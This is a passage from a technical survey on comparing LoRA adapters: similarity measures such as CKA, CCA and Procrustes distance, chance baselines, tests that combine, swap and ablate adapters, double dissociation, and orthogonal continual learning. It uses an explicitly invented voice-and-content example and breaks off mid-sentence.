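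The sizes of the changes should also be reported alongside the cosines, since an adapter that does almost nothing can have a low cosine with everything. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) includes such a check in an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, which trained a LoRA adapter together with a second component that modifies activations directly. Across 100 prompts, their activation changes had high cosines when trained without a constraint, and very small cosines when training forced them to be orthogonal. The second component's weights were still substantial in the constrained version, so the low cosines weren't caused by it shrinking to nothing.

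Searching activations for the directions of the weight updates is no substitute for comparing the activations themselves. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026), linear classifiers identified an adapter's training objective perfectly from activations, and so did an analysis of the weight changes. Yet the highest cosine between a classifier's direction and a singular vector of an update was about 0.098, and the mean was 0.015. The paper concludes that the two methods are geometrically independent. That is possible, but unrelated directions in a 3,000-dimensional space also have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.015. Also, the direction that best separates two groups of activations may not be the direction in which fine-tuning moved them.

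### CKA and related measures

Researchers often compare activations with centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way to compare neural networks. After subtracting the mean of each column from X and Y, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

CKA runs from 0 to 1. Its numerator also equals tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). XXᵀ is an n × n grid of dot products between the rows of X, so it shows which inputs have similar activations. CKA is the cosine between that grid and the corresponding one for Y. It is high when pairs of inputs that are close together in X are also close together in Y.

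Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the ones before. The mean squared correlation is

‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²_F / p,

where the columns of Q_X and Q_Y are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of X and Y, and p is the smaller number of columns. This looks just like the overlap score, but the subspaces are different. A column of X has one entry per input, so CCA compares subspaces in the n-dimensional space of inputs, whereas the overlap score compares subspaces of the residual stream.

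Applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change the CCA result. At the output of a single matrix, B therefore has no effect (as long as its columns are linearly independent), and CCA depends only on the responses A₁x and A₂x. The mean squared correlation between these responses is the activation-weighted overlap. This makes CCA a good test of whether two adapters respond to the same inputs, but it can't measure whether they write to the same output directions.

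Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating or reflecting one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, min ‖XQ − Y‖_F over all rotations and reflections Q. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, computes the distances between inputs' activations within each set, then correlates the two sets of distances.

| Measure | High similarity means | What it ignores |
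| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | Inputs have similar dot products with one another | Rotation, overall size, average change |
| CCA | Each set of activations linearly predicts the other | Any invertible linear map, including the size of each direction |
| Procrustes distance | A rotation brings the two sets close together | Rotation, and overall size if one normalises first |
| Representational similarity analysis | The same pairs of inputs are far apart | Overall size, and rotation for Euclidean or cosine distances |
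| Overlap of leading directions | The changes use the same directions | Which inputs cause which changes |

The details of each method can change which transformations affect its result. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that representational similarity analysis can be sensitive to rotation, for example when the distances come from correlations. Procrustes distance can also be useful for comparing weights, depending on what one rotates. Zhang and Zhou used it to measure how far an A matrix moved during training, which was at most about 14%. Their rotation mixes the r rows of A and doesn't rotate the input space, so it leaves the subspace that A reads from unchanged.

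### Why CKA can't show that subspaces are distinct

Rotating the activations doesn't change CKA, and the proof takes one line. If Q is a rotation, then QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

CKA depends on X only through XXᵀ, so CKA(XQ, Y) = CKA(X, Y) for any orthogonal matrix Q. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists this invariance among CKA's defining features. If X is a set of activation changes that uses only the first 16 directions of the stream, and Q swaps those directions with the next 16, then X and XQ lie in orthogonal subspaces, but their CKA is 1.

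In the opposite case, both adapters write to the same single direction. X and Y then each have one nonzero column, and CKA reduces to the squared correlation between those columns. If the adapters respond to unrelated features of the text, CKA is zero even though the subspaces are identical.

Four prompts cover every combination of voice (the naturalist's or plain) and subject (Port Ennis or Dunmarrow). Let s be +1 for the naturalist's voice and −1 for plain prose, and let t be +1 for Port Ennis and −1 for Dunmarrow. The two adapters can write to perpendicular directions e₁ and e₂.

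| Change from adapter 1 | Change from adapter 2 | Overlap score | CKA | Cosines on the four prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s·e₁ | s·e₁ | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| s·e₁ | s·e₂ | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| s·e₁ | t·e₁ | 1 | 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| s·e₁ | t·e₂ | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

So CKA measures whether two adapters arrange the inputs alike, but not whether they use distinct subspaces. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *From Plato to Aristotle* that linear CKA depends only on the distances between inputs, up to an overall scale. Those distances don't show where in the stream the activations lie.

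A CKA of 0 means that the columns of X and Y, which lie in the space of inputs, span orthogonal subspaces. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the case where representations "span orthogonal subspaces", which could be misread as saying that two adapters write to orthogonal directions. The third row of the table shows that this doesn't follow.

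Ignoring rotation is sensible when comparing separately trained networks, because the same feature can lie along different directions in each. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks from different random starts and tried to match each layer with its counterpart in the other networks. CKA found the right match 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for CCA and its variants. But two adapters for one model write to the same residual stream, whose directions have the same meaning for both, so ignoring rotation discards the information we need about which directions each adapter changes.

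*MASA* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used CKA to decide which parts of an adapter neighbouring layers could share. The responses Ax were more similar from layer to layer than the full changes BAx, so its adapter shares A matrices between neighbouring layers. It scored 1.08 percentage points higher than ordinary LoRA on a broad knowledge test, though it also used several A matrices at once. The design may well work, but the CKA scores aren't evidence that the original A matrices read from the same directions. Neighbouring layers have similar inputs because they work on the same residual stream, and two different random matrices can both roughly preserve the distances between those inputs, so the responses can get a high CKA score even when the matrices read from different directions.

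### Few samples and many dimensions

CKA can also be high for activations that have nothing to do with each other. For two random matrices with n rows and d columns each, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues give simplifies to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1).

With 4,096 columns and 200 inputs, that is 0.95. It falls to 0.5 with about 4,100 inputs and to 0.09 with about 41,000. A CKA of 0.9 between a voice change and a content change on 200 prompts could therefore be due entirely to the small sample size.

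Shi and colleagues show that the chance level follows the effective dimension, the number of directions that carry most of the variation, so the number of columns isn't always the right d. An activation change at the output of one rank-16 update uses at most 16 directions. If it used them equally, chance CKA for 200 inputs would be about 0.07. Later layers can spread the change over many more directions, so the chance level can rise from layer to layer even if the adapters are no more alike.

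CCA fails more abruptly because it ignores invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that does this gives the same score for all activations whose rank equals the number of inputs, which can happen once there are at least as many dimensions as inputs. Reducing the activations to their leading directions first can avoid this, but the result then depends on how many directions one keeps.

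Debiased CKA, one of the two main corrections for CKA, removes the terms that compare an input with itself, which cause most of the inflation. It can be negative, so its average can be close to zero for unrelated activations. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings, ordinary CKA was high even after they shuffled the recordings so that the recordings no longer matched the images. Debiased CKA was close to zero for shuffled and random data, and slightly positive for correctly matched recordings.

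The second correction uses shuffling directly and works for any similarity measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of Y many times and recompute the score each time. They choose a threshold τ near the top of the shuffled scores, such as the 95th percentile, and rescale the observed score s to

(s − τ) / (s_max − τ),

or to zero if s is below τ. Here s_max is the highest possible score, which is 1 for CKA. Procrustes distance needs a similar correction, as it also depends on the ratio of dimensions to inputs.

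Shuffling only works if the rows are interchangeable. Tokens from the same passage are not, so it is safer to use one token per passage or to shuffle whole passages. The null hypothesis is also narrow: X and Y have no relationship at all. Two adapters that process the same text will almost always be related, because both respond to the same x. Beating the shuffled score is therefore not enough to show that voice and content are entangled, and adapters for unrelated tasks are still needed as a baseline. The overlap between leading directions needs the same baseline, since activation changes tend to favour certain directions and unrelated adapters can easily exceed k/d.

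Reporting only the most similar pair of layers also inflates the score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same search to the shuffled data. After the correction, they found that CKA no longer showed a clear trend towards larger vision and language models becoming more alike. Shi and colleagues dispute that conclusion. In one family of language models, they found that the correction turned a positive trend (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). They attribute the reversal to the chance level rising with effective dimension. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend stayed positive. Two adapters for one model have matching layers, so one can skip the search and avoid the problem by comparing, for example, layer 20 with layer 20.

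Chun and colleagues show that a score debiased for the number of inputs is still too low when only some of a network's units are measured. For example, if two identical representations vary equally in 300 dimensions and we record a different random set of 200 units from each, the expected score is about 0.4 instead of 1. Their estimator corrects for sampling both inputs and units. With a language model, it is simpler to keep all the coordinates.

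### A study of adapters in Gemma-2-9B

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) applied several of these measures to the same adapters and got conflicting results. The study trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 10,000 general instructions and recorded the activation changes at six of the model's 42 layers. It compared each adapter's changes with the original model's activations, so it tested whether an adapter uses new directions, not whether two adapters use different ones.

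The comparison uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers often treat each of these decoder directions as a feature that the model represents. Prasanth K trained a new autoencoder on the activation changes for each rank and layer, then compared its 16,384 decoder directions with those of an existing autoencoder for the original model.

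| Measure | Result | Expected for random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest cosine with any original direction, averaged over the new directions | About 0.071 | About 0.067 |
| Mean principal angle between the leading 256 directions | 72° to 75° | About 77° |
| CKA between original activations and activation changes, layer 18 | 0.05 to 0.08 | Depends on sample size and effective dimension |
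| The same, layer 38 | 0.67 to 0.69 | Depends on sample size and effective dimension |

The first two rows don't support Prasanth K's conclusion that adapters work in a subspace geometrically separate from the original model's features. The study compares the cosine of 0.071 with zero, the expected value for a single pair of random directions. But for each new direction it uses the highest of 16,384 cosines, and the highest of that many random cosines is about 0.067 in this model's 3,584 dimensions. The principal angles are also slightly smaller than those between random subspaces, so the two dictionaries are, if anything, a little more aligned than chance.

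A robustness check in the study strengthens the case for alignment. The mean angle stayed within 2° of its reported value as k ranged from 64 to 512. For random subspaces, it would fall from about 83° to about 71° over that range, because larger subspaces overlap more by chance. An angle near 74° at k = 64 therefore implies at least three times the chance overlap. So the leading directions of the two dictionaries do partly overlap, though the result at k = 256 alone barely shows it.

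The measures differ most clearly across layers. The cosines and principal angles barely change with depth or rank, while CKA is roughly ten times as high at layer 38 as at layer 18. Prasanth K treats the low CKA at layer 18 as further evidence of separation, but by that standard the adapters should be far less separate at layer 38, yet the angles there are about the same. These results are consistent if the measures capture different properties. At layer 38, the adapters' changes may arrange the inputs much as the original activations do while using largely different directions, as in the second row of the four-prompt table.

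The study's other main evidence is that the original autoencoder reconstructs the activation changes with errors larger than the changes at every layer and rank, so outputting all zeros would have been more accurate. The new autoencoders had errors of 34% to 65% on text not used to train them. But the original autoencoder was trained on whole activations, so a difference between two activations is an unusual input for it, even if that difference lies entirely in familiar directions. A fairer baseline would be its error on the difference between the original model's activations for two similar prompts.

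Prasanth K acknowledges several limitations. All the adapters used one random seed. The study also did not compare two autoencoders trained separately on the original model, and these might learn different directions too. The adapted models gave the same answers as the original on test prompts, so the study could not connect the activation changes to any change in behaviour.

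## What do adding, removing and swapping adapters show?

Two updates can interfere even when their output sides are orthogonal and their activation changes are unrelated, because later layers may mix their effects. Running the model with different combinations of adapters and scoring its answers tests for interference directly.

### The two-by-two test

In this invented example, the model answers the same questions four times: with no adapter, with the naturalist adapter, with the Port Ennis adapter, and with both. Each set of answers gets a score for voice success, the share that a classifier assigns to the naturalist, and a score for content accuracy, the share that give the trained fact.

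| Active adapters | Voice success | Voice log-odds | Content accuracy | Content log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | −2.94 | 2% | −3.89 |
| Voice | 80% | 1.39 | 2% | −3.89 |
| Content | 5% | −2.94 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Both | 78% | 1.27 | 45% | −0.20 |

The log-odds of a success rate p is L = log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. The interaction is

I = L_both − L_voice − L_content + L_none.

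The interaction term is zero if the two adapters' effects add up on the log-odds scale, and negative if the adapters achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects. It is −0.12 for voice and −1.05 for content. Converted back to odds, the voice adapter cuts the odds of recalling a fact by about 65%, while the content adapter cuts the odds of writing like the naturalist by only 11%. A single combined score would hide that almost all the interference comes from the voice adapter.

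A zero interaction doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose the questions cover facts that the original model already knows, and the voice adapter lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.8 whether or not the content adapter is active. The interaction is zero, yet the voice adapter still damages recall. The cross effects therefore need to be reported too. These are the change that the voice adapter alone makes to the content score and the change that the content adapter alone makes to the voice score. Both are zero in the table, but an accuracy of 2% can barely fall. Adding some questions that the original model can answer would make the check more sensitive.

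Questions about things the training data never mentioned, such as the colour of the Port Ennis town hall, can also reveal invented facts, which a test of accuracy on known facts would miss. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026), which trains one adapter on each user's history, reports that the adapters capture style well but confidently invent facts where the history has none.

### Floors, ceilings and small samples

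Raw percentages are misleading near 0% and 100%. An adapter that raises the log-odds by 2 increases a success rate from 0.5% to 3.6%, from 50% to 88%, or from 95% to 99.3%. These gains of 3, 38 and 4 percentage points differ only because the starting rates differ. Subtracting percentages could therefore produce a large interaction between two adapters whose effects on the log-odds are additive.

Some interactions change sign on a scale other than log-odds, but those in the table don't. The voice adapter leaves an accuracy of 2% unchanged but lowers one of 70% to 45%, so the interaction is negative on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

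Log-odds also magnify noise when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 2% is two correct answers, and one more would raise the log-odds by 0.42. If the four cells were independent samples of 100 questions, the standard error of the content interaction would be about 1.05, as large as the interaction, and nearly all of it would come from the two cells at 2%. Comparing only the "content" and "both" cells gives the same difference of −1.05 with a standard error of 0.30. So 100 questions are enough to show that adding the voice adapter lowers recall, but not to estimate the interaction well.

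Making the model choose between "1871" and "1850" avoids a floor effect. The score is already a log-odds, so one can compute an interaction for every prompt, even when the model would rarely give either date on its own.

### Combining knowledge and task adapters

Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks*, trained 1,000 knowledge adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each on one Wikipedia article and machine-written rewrites of it. They also trained an adapter for each of five tasks, using examples based on other articles. LAG combines these adapters by picking one of each kind for every token and layer. It first shortlists the 20 adapters whose leading input direction responds most strongly to the token's activation, then picks the one with the largest response across all its input directions.

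Each score below is a percentage of the model's score when it is given the correct knowledge and task adapters. In the last two columns, a text search picks the knowledge adapter and LAG picks the task adapter.

| Task | No adapter | Knowledge only | Knowledge and task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 69.3 | 70.2 | 99.0 |
| Fact checking | 73.2 | 75.9 | 99.3 |
| Matching names to articles | 29.8 | 35.3 | 88.2 |
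| Filling in a missing fact | 39.4 | 50.9 | 88.0 |
| Question answering | 86.0 | 80.5 | 86.4 |
| Average | 59.5 | 62.6 | 92.2 |

When LAG picks both adapters, the average is 92.1. So the task adapters remain useful when a knowledge adapter is active, and adding a task adapter more than makes up for the 5.5-point drop that knowledge adapters alone cause in question answering.

However, the main comparison has no results for task adapters alone, so it can't be used to calculate the interaction. The task adapters might score 92 by themselves, which would mean the knowledge adapters contribute nothing, or they might score much less. Each task also has only one score, which mixes knowing the fact with giving the answer in the required form. A voice–content test needs results for all four cells, with separate scores for voice and content.

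Adapters that all teach content can combine much less well. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, trained a separate adapter on each document for Qwen3-8B, then averaged the adapters of the documents that a search returned for each question. When the number of documents rose from one to three, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 4.9% on questions about company finances and from 57.4% to 23.5% on technical support questions. With no document, the model scored 2.9% and 21.1%, so averaging three adapters removed nearly all the accuracy gained from using one.

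Averaging three adapters cuts each to a third of its strength, which could explain the weaker recall even if the other two adapters don't interfere. Running the correct adapter alone at a third of its strength would distinguish between the two explanations.

Adapters that don't interfere may still fail on questions that need both. Suppose one adapter teaches that the Port Ennis lighthouse keeper is Ada Finch, and another that Ada Finch was born in Dunmarrow. *Position* (2025), a critique of reusing adapters, argues from a theoretical model that adding the two won't teach the language model where the keeper was born. The second adapter's contribution doesn't depend on which person the first fact identifies, so the language model can't connect the two facts. Voice and content don't have to be chained in this way, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to interfere.

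### Swapping adapters and matching their size

The drop in recall from 70% to 45% in the invented example might have little to do with voice, because any second adapter of that size could disturb the activations that the content adapter relies on. One can check this by replacing the naturalist adapter with a control, such as a translation adapter rescaled to the same norm. If recall with the control is 47%, the harm is general, but if it is 68%, the harm is specific to the naturalist adapter.

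A random adapter of equal rank and norm is easier to make but is too weak a control, because real activations are concentrated in certain directions and random input directions may capture very little of them. Even two trained adapters with equal weight norms can change the activations by different amounts, so the size of these changes needs checking too. *LoRAtorio* (2025), which combines adapters for image generation, warns that treating all adapters alike can favour those with the strongest activations.

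A swap test keeps the number of adapters fixed, so any general harm from having a second adapter largely cancels out. Replacing the naturalist adapter with a chatty one, while keeping the Port Ennis adapter for set A, should change the voice but leave the date at 1871. Replacing the set A adapter with the one for set B, while keeping the naturalist adapter, should change the date to 1850 but not the voice. If recall is 45% with either voice, voice adapters in general may be the problem. If it rises to 68% with the chatty voice, the problem is specific to the naturalist adapter. Swapping in a seed replicate shows how much the scores vary when only the randomness of training changes.

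The crossed set of nine adapters allows a swap by arithmetic. Take the adapter for the naturalist and set A, subtract the one for the naturalist and Dunmarrow, and add the one for the chatty voice and Dunmarrow. If each update is a common part plus a voice part plus a content part, the result is

(M + V_naturalist + C_A) − (M + V_naturalist + C_Dunmarrow) + (M + V_chatty + C_Dunmarrow) = M + V_chatty + C_A.

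The model should then output the facts of set A in the chatty voice, and its scores can be compared with those of the adapter trained on that combination. The test is demanding because the three remainders (the R terms) don't cancel. A failure could mean that voice and content don't separate, or merely that the runs had different random starts.

### Scale sweeps and the disentanglement error

A scale sweep multiplies the voice update by α_v and the content update by α_c, and scores the model at every combination. Seven values of each, from 0 to 1.5, give 49 models. If the voice update doesn't affect recall, content accuracy stays the same as α_v rises. If accuracy falls, the sweep shows whether a weaker voice adapter would avoid the problem. In the invented example, α_v = 0.7 might give 74% for voice and 66% for content, in which case the interference at full strength would matter much less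 in practice.

Fixed, equal scales can understate how well two adapters combine. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) merged pairs of adapters trained on different skills, using optimised weights for each adapter. On mathematical word problems, their method beat other ways of merging adapters by an average of 43% and beat training on mixed data by 12%.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* condenses a sweep into one number per combination, the disentanglement error. It measures how far a model is from weight disentanglement, in which each update acts only on its own task's inputs. For two updates τ₁ and τ₂, it is

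ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σ_t E[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α_t τ_t), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))],

where the sum runs over the two tasks and the average E is over inputs x from task t. In the experiments, dist is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match. The error is therefore the share of task 1's predictions that change when update 2 is added, plus the share of task 2's that change when update 1 is added.

For voice and content, which share the same prompts, the error has to compare one aspect of the answer at a time:

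ξ_content = the share of prompts on which adding the voice update changes the fact stated,

ξ_voice = the share of prompts on which adding the content update changes the voice that a classifier assigns.

In the invented example, ξ_content is at least 0.25, since accuracy fell by 25 points, but it could be higher. If adding the voice update corrected 10% of the answers and spoiled 35%, accuracy would also fall by 25 points, but ξ_content would be at least 0.45. The error can also be zero because the model learned nothing from the content adapter, so it needs to appear alongside the accuracy scores. The model should always choose its most probable next token, because random sampling would change some answers even without the voice update.

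The original experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The error was small near the original weights and grew once the scales passed 1. Adding the updates for eight image-classification tasks raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, about 77% of what separate fine-tunes achieved. In the largest model, the figure was about 89%. The experimenters also repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. Separate fine-tunes of the smallest network reached 48.5%, but adding their updates gave 5.5%, about the same as no training. So the updates' partial independence depended on pretraining, not just on having separate training sets.

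They also subtracted updates to make the model forget a task. They scaled each update as far as they could while preserving 95% of the accuracy on a control task. In the smallest model, this lowered accuracy on the target task from 48.4% to 24.0%. Subtracting the naturalist update would reveal little, because the original model sounds like the naturalist only 5% of the time. Subtraction would be more informative for a voice that the original model often uses.

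Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model gave better results, with accuracy on the target task falling to 10.9% for about the same control accuracy. In a linear model, the effects of two updates on the raw outputs add exactly, but each update can still change the outputs on the other task's inputs, so linearity alone doesn't make the error zero. Liu and colleagues note that this method can double memory use and make training two to three times slower.

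The sweep should include unequal scales. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) found errors consistently close to zero when the two scales were equal, the usual choice in merging. Someone who wants a faint trace of the naturalist with full recall of Port Ennis also needs to know the errors at unequal scales.

### Removing part of an adapter

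Ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what stops working, can show where the voice adapter interferes with recall. With both adapters active, one sets the voice adapter's update to zero in one layer at a time. If removing the update in layer 20 raises recall from 45% to 66% and lowers voice success only from 78% to 76%, most of the interference comes from a part of the adapter that contributes little to the voice. If voice success instead falls to 40%, the voice and the interference both depend on that layer.

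Removing the adapter from one layer can have little effect because other layers do the same job. It also helps to test the adapter in one layer alone, and to remove it from neighbouring layers in groups.

The singular value decomposition can be used to remove only part of an adapter, because dropping one term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ removes a single pair of input and output directions. Dropping the largest term also shrinks the adapter, so the control must have the same reduced norm. If the singular values are 9, 8, 7.5, 2 and 1.9, the norm is 14.5, and dropping the first term lowers it to 11.3. Shrinking the whole update by 22% gives a control with a norm of 11.3 and all its directions intact. If both versions improve recall equally, removing the first pair of directions helps no more than shrinking the whole update.

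*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) includes controls of this kind. It identified the 1% of model components most important for sentences with hierarchical grammar, as in human languages, and the 1% most important for artificial sentences with rules based on word order. It then separately removed each set and a random set of components from seven models. On hierarchical English sentences, the three removals had significantly different effects. On the artificial sentences, removing either selected set had a different effect from removing the random set, but the effects of removing the two selected sets did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.73). Without the random set as a comparison, this lack of a significant difference could have meant that neither selected set mattered for the artificial sentences.

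### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used brain damage to infer which abilities are separate. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two patients with opposite memory problems. After surgery on his temporal lobes, patient HM could repeat six digits but could not store new events in long-term memory. After a head injury, patient KF could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. This pattern, in which each patient fails at the task the other can do, is called a double dissociation. The pattern counted against the leading theory of the time, which held that everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory.

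One patient is not enough to show that two tasks rely on separate systems, because one task may just be harder. Someone who can read common words but not rare ones needn't have a separate system for each. Two patients can also mislead if a single system is more damaged in one than in the other, and the two tasks decline at different rates. The psychologist Tim Shallice showed that a crossover, in which patient A does better than patient B on task 1 but worse on task 2, rules out this explanation. If both tasks relied on one system and the patients differed only in how much of it was left, the less damaged patient would do at least as well on both.

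The crossover rule is useful for adapters because it compares voice scores only with voice scores and content scores only with content scores, so the two kinds of score needn't be comparable. Suppose one adapter teaches both the naturalist's voice and the Port Ennis facts. Removing its early layers leaves voice success at 75% and accuracy at 20%, while removing its late layers leaves them at 30% and 65%. This is a crossover because voice success is lower without the late layers, while accuracy is lower without the early ones.

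Separately trained adapters almost always show a double dissociation. In the two-by-two example, the voice adapter alone gives 80% for voice and 2% for content, and the content adapter alone gives 5% for voice and 70% for content. Despite this, the adapters interfere when both are active. Removing whole adapters therefore shows that their training had different effects, but only the "both" cell shows whether those effects are independent.

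Even a crossover from partial damage can arise without separate modules. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) studied a small neural network that pronounces written words through their meanings. Removing 20% of the connections from spelling mainly impaired its reading of abstract words. Removing 70% of the connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which correct errors in the meaning, mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Both pathways processed all the words. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so it relied more on the clean-up units to read them and more on the direct connections from spelling to read abstract words.

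Random damage to a single pathway can also produce an apparent double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that such cases can be the two tails of a bell curve. Davies describes a later simulation in which each of 13,720 copies of a network lost a random 1% of its connections. By a strict criterion, 126 copies kept regular verbs but lost irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen copies form a double dissociation is about 1.3 in a million, but a search through all the copies will find 126 such pairs.

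In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) repeated Plaut's experiment with a simpler network and 100 simulated patients. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning hurt abstract words more in most patients and concrete words more in others. Damage to the connections within meaning hurt concrete words more, apart from a few borderline cases. The evidence for the first result is fairly weak, because they required only one patient of each kind and set no minimum difference between the two deficits.

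Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that many such results come from networks that are too small. If a few units carry most of the signal, each acts like a module, and removing one can hurt almost any group of items. When Bullinaria used larger networks, apparent double dissociations became single ones, and irregular or rare items always failed first. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each. Bullinaria accepts that Plaut's two pathways produce a real double dissociation but points out that they do different work, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call them modules.

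Davies replies that double dissociation was always meant as evidence rather than proof. It favours separate systems to the extent that they make the observed pattern more probable than a single system would, and other evidence can outweigh it. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, is more sceptical. He denies that double dissociation is a reliable general method for discovering mental structure, though he allows that even a single dissociation can be hard for some models to explain.

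For adapters, Plaut's result means that a crossover from removing parts shows only that those parts contribute to voice and content in different proportions, not that either part serves one purpose alone. Bullinaria's point about size applies even though language models are enormous, because a rank-16 update has only 16 directions in each matrix, and one or two may account for most of its effect. The search problem is also serious, because one type of matrix allows 512 single-direction ablations (16 directions in each of 32 layers). Any that look selective therefore need a second test on new questions.

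Adapters have some advantages over patients. An experimenter can remove the same part from several seed replicates, vary how much is removed, and put it back. If removing a part abolishes the voice and adding only that part to the original model restores it, the case for a separate voice component is much stronger than removal alone could make it.

The voice and content scores must also be able to vary independently. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to test whether damage to language models impairs comprehension and production together, then withdrew the result. Its comprehension and production scores both included the log-probability of the same target word, and this shared term explained most of their variation and created the apparent link. The measure of selective damage also depended on how the scores were scaled. The voice and content scores could be linked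 in the same way if both used the probability of the sentence "The light at Port Ennis was first kindled, I am assured, in 1871." A voice adapter that made "kindled" more likely would raise both. The content score should use only the probability of the date, and the voice score only that of the words around it.

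## Do orthogonal updates interfere less?

Each new pair of adapters has to be tested from scratch on many questions. Comparing two subspaces takes seconds, and it could replace much of this testing if updates with little overlap reliably interfered less. The evidence that they do is mixed, partly because several of the experiments were unlikely to detect a benefit even if one existed.

### What a simple expansion predicts

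Let θ_c be the model's weights after content training, L_c the loss on content questions, and τ_v the whole voice update. For a small τ_v, adding the voice update changes the content loss by about

L_c(θ_c + τ_v) − L_c(θ_c) ≈ gᵀτ_v + ½ τ_vᵀHτ_v,

where g is the gradient of L_c at θ_c. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If content training has converged, g is close to zero and the second term dominates. The harm then depends on whether the voice update moves the weights in directions where the content loss curves sharply. The angle between the two updates doesn't appear in the formula.

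For example, suppose a model has two weights and content training changed only the first. Suppose also that the content loss then rises by 10w² if the second weight moves by w, but hardly changes if the first moves. A voice update of (0, 0.5) is orthogonal to the content update but raises the content loss by 2.5, while an update of (0.5, 0) is parallel to it and leaves the loss almost unchanged.

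Orthogonality therefore helps only to the extent that the content loss is sensitive to the same directions in which content training moved the weights. These directions plausibly match, since training tends to move weights that affect the loss. But the Port Ennis adapter also relies on abilities of the original model that it never had to change, such as recognising a place name. The naturalist adapter could damage those abilities while staying orthogonal to the Port Ennis update.

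### Adapters trained one after another

The best evidence that orthogonality helps comes from O-LoRA, a method for training a model on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method, which freezes each finished adapter and trains a new one for the next task. A penalty on the dot products between the new adapter's directions and the old ones pushes the new directions towards orthogonality with the old. The method assumes that an adapter's directions can stand in for the gradients of its task, so it doesn't need to store old data.

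The most useful comparison is with a version that also adds and freezes one adapter per task but has no penalty. The penalty raised T5-large's average accuracy after the last task from 66.4% to 75.8% on five text-classification tasks, and from 61.2% to 69.6% on a series of 15 tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on the classification tasks after general instruction training. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, fell from 37.5% to 28.6% without the penalty and to 33.6% with it.

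These effects are large, but the new adapter trains while the old ones are active, so it can learn to adjust to them, which separately trained adapters cannot do. Shrinking the new adapter's entries is also enough to lower the penalty, so a stricter comparison would use updates of the same size.

"Orthogonal adapters" can also refer to orthogonality on either the output or the input side of an update. O-LoRA writes the update as AB, so the A in its penalty holds the output directions, which are the columns of B in the usual notation. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) writes the same constraint as BᵢᵀBₜ = 0. Other methods constrain the input side.

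In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Steele tested O-LoRA on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, split into ten tasks, and found almost no benefit. Average forgetting, the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks, was 13.5% with ordinary adapters and 12.9% with O-LoRA (p = 0.73). Steele concludes that methods like O-LoRA help little when tasks are already well separated.

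The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. O-LoRA increased the average smallest angle between the tasks' gradient subspaces only from 1.05 to 1.06 radians (about 60° in both cases), so the results can't show how changing the angle would affect forgetting. Each method also had only five training runs, and these varied enough that the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4.5 points less forgetting with O-LoRA to 3.3 points more.

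### A law with the wrong sign

Steele also proposes a formula for forgetting,

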